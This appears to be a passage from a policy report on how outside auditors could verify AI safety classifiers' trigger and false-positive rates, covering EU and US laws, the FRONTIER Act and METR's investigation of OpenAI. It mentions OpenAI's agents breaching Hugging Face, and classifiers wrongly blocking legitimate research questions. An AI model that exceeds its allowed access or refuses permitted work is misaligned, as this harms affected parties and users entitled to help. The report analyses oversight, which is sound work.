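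In *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci compared 353 million moderation records that eight large social media platforms submitted under the Act with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable part of the data was inconsistent, most of all at X. The study didn't test error rates, but a platform that can't count its decisions consistently is unlikely to calculate a reliable error rate from them.

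The Act goes beyond public reports by letting national regulators approve researchers to receive non-public data from the largest platforms for studies of serious risks to society. Even a legal right to data can be hard to use. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

**The EU code of practice** is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter requires makers of the most capable models to assess serious risks, test their safeguards and report to the Commission's AI Office. A company could do all of this using only evidence about misuse, without reporting its trigger rates. The AI Act itself lets the Commission demand information to check compliance. That could include trigger rates, but the public would not necessarily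 see them.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Wrongly blocking a biology question falls far below that threshold. SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit, and it defines reportable incidents narrowly. Goyal and colleagues note that even the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting. SB 53 does prohibit materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company that invented a figure for how many weapons requests its classifier stops might break that rule, but one that published a misleading false-positive rate probably wouldn't.

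**The FRONTIER Act**, or H.R. 9925, would give auditors much more power. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) names sponsors from both parties. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up two kinds of outside review:

- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own risk framework.
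- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an independent verification organisation, which would need a federal licence and would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate.

Both kinds of reviewer would get access to the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. The lists of what they must report don't include trigger or false-positive rates, but two provisions could still lead reviewers to cover them. Applicants for a licence would propose their own metrics, which could include these rates. The bill also defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a verifier could reasonably argue that blocking legitimate research reduces those benefits.

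A third provision could keep the figures from the public. It would let developers redact published reports to protect trade secrets or "risk-prevention mechanisms", which plainly include safety classifiers. Developers would have to describe and justify each redaction and send the unredacted reports to the Commerce Department.

The bill is some way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. An earlier draft had drawn industry objections to what one critic called its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

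The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing or incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws.

### How terms of access shape findings

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much depends on the terms of an auditor's contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI first invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to its offices for two days in late July. In their first report, they raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, so OpenAI invited them back for two days. In their second report,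 they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts for a third visit.

OpenAI's cooperation improved the findings, as METR acknowledges. But if the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the researchers would have had to rely on the first dataset. An auditor of trigger rates could easily face the same problem if, for example, the first extract from the logs left out one product. The contract should therefore allow the auditor to return with further questions.

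OpenAI also used its right to redact non-public information. The researchers' private report included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some quantitative detail. METR could tell readers whether the redactions mattered, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted.

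That safeguard works well for an investigation whose main findings are descriptions of events. It would be much weaker for an audit of trigger rates, where the findings are numbers. If a report said only "OpenAI redacted the false-positive rate", it would be accurate, but readers would learn almost nothing about how the classifier performs.

An auditor may also soften a report even when nothing is redacted. METR took no payment, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. METR is unusual in admitting this, but any auditor who needs a vendor's goodwill for the next audit will feel the same pressure.

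According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved. For a safety classifier, the equivalent would be permission to run it on requests the auditor chooses, in addition to reading past decisions.

A wider dispute over publication followed in the autumn. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to competitors. Measures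 under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

A rule against auditors working at two companies at once would hamper audits of trigger rates. Vendors define triggers differently, and an auditor who had seen both companies' logs could make their trigger rates comparable. Two auditors could still do this if they agreed on definitions in advance, but neither could check the other's work.

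*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to conclude and publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators can disclose any large cuts.

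Anthropic's rule is understandable for a firm that has never handled such material, but it gives the least freedom to auditors with no existing relationship with the company, whom sceptical readers might trust most. No one quoted by Reuters disputes that trade secrets need protection, but according to a person with knowledge of past dealings, information that companies regard as secret can also be relevant to judging risk.

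More evaluators have since gained access. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees access to internal AI tools but can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of OpenAI's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

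### Four possible arrangements

The supporters in the table favour the general approach, but not necessarily its use on safety classifiers, because none of the proposals below was written for trigger rates.

| Arrangement | What the public would learn | Main weakness | Who supports the approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public totals | Trigger rates for broad categories and products | Nobody outside checks them | EU lawmakers, for online platforms |
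| Confidential access for accredited auditors | An audited false-positive rate, if the contract allows it | The vendor may choose, pay and redact the auditor | Brundage and colleagues, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors |
| Access for government bodies only | Whatever the government releases | Little public scrutiny | Anthropic, for safeguard testing before release |
| Vendor reporting with spot checks | Regular figures, some of them verified | Rare checks can miss short-lived errors | Brundage and colleagues support similar monitoring |

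Public totals are the cheapest option and would at least end the confusion over whether vendors are counting requests, sessions or users. They can't provide a false-positive rate unless someone labels a sample, and if the vendor labels it, readers have to trust the vendor's definition of a mistake. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

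Accredited auditors could see those details. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. They say companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second, at which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. To keep auditors independent, they want disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. A non-profit body would accredit and discipline auditors, much as a US board oversees the accountants who audit listed companies.

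Under the proposal, companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions. The public could get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators received the full one. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. The proposal does not list false positives, but auditors would also verify companies' claims about safety, which could reasonably include a claim that safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions.

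Critics doubt that auditors can be independent if developers hire them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. That might improve scrutiny of dangerous failures, but it would do little about false positives. An insurer pays when a model contributes to an attack but not when it refuses to help a vaccine researcher, so insurers would probably favour stricter blocking.

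**Government access** best protects information that could help attackers, and agencies already have the expertise. Its weakness is secrecy. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but Semafor reported that only a few people had seen it and that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for related records. The Cato Institute argues that governing in secret invites distrust, abuse and cronyism. Auditing trigger rates raises a further problem, because a national security agency has a strong interest in stopping misuse and little reason to count a student's blocked homework questions.

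With **spot checks**, the vendor would do the routine counting and an auditor would verify part of it. Suppose a vendor reports weekly figures and an auditor labels 1,000 triggers from each of four randomly chosen weeks a year, which would take about 270 hours in total. If the vendor had misreported 13 of the 52 weeks, the auditor would have a 70% chance of choosing at least one of them. If it had misreported only one, the chance would be 8%. Spot checks on this scale could therefore deter sustained misreporting, but they would probably miss a single misreported week before a product launch. Brundage and colleagues favour a related combination of periodic audits, automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes.

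For false positives, spot checks by an accredited auditor would probably offer the best value. They need far less access than a full safety audit, and the sensitive parts (the users' requests, the exact totals and the share of harmful requests caught) could stay confidential. The public would need only a few rounded rates with their margins of error. The vendor would have to agree by contract, before anyone knew those rates, not to redact them.
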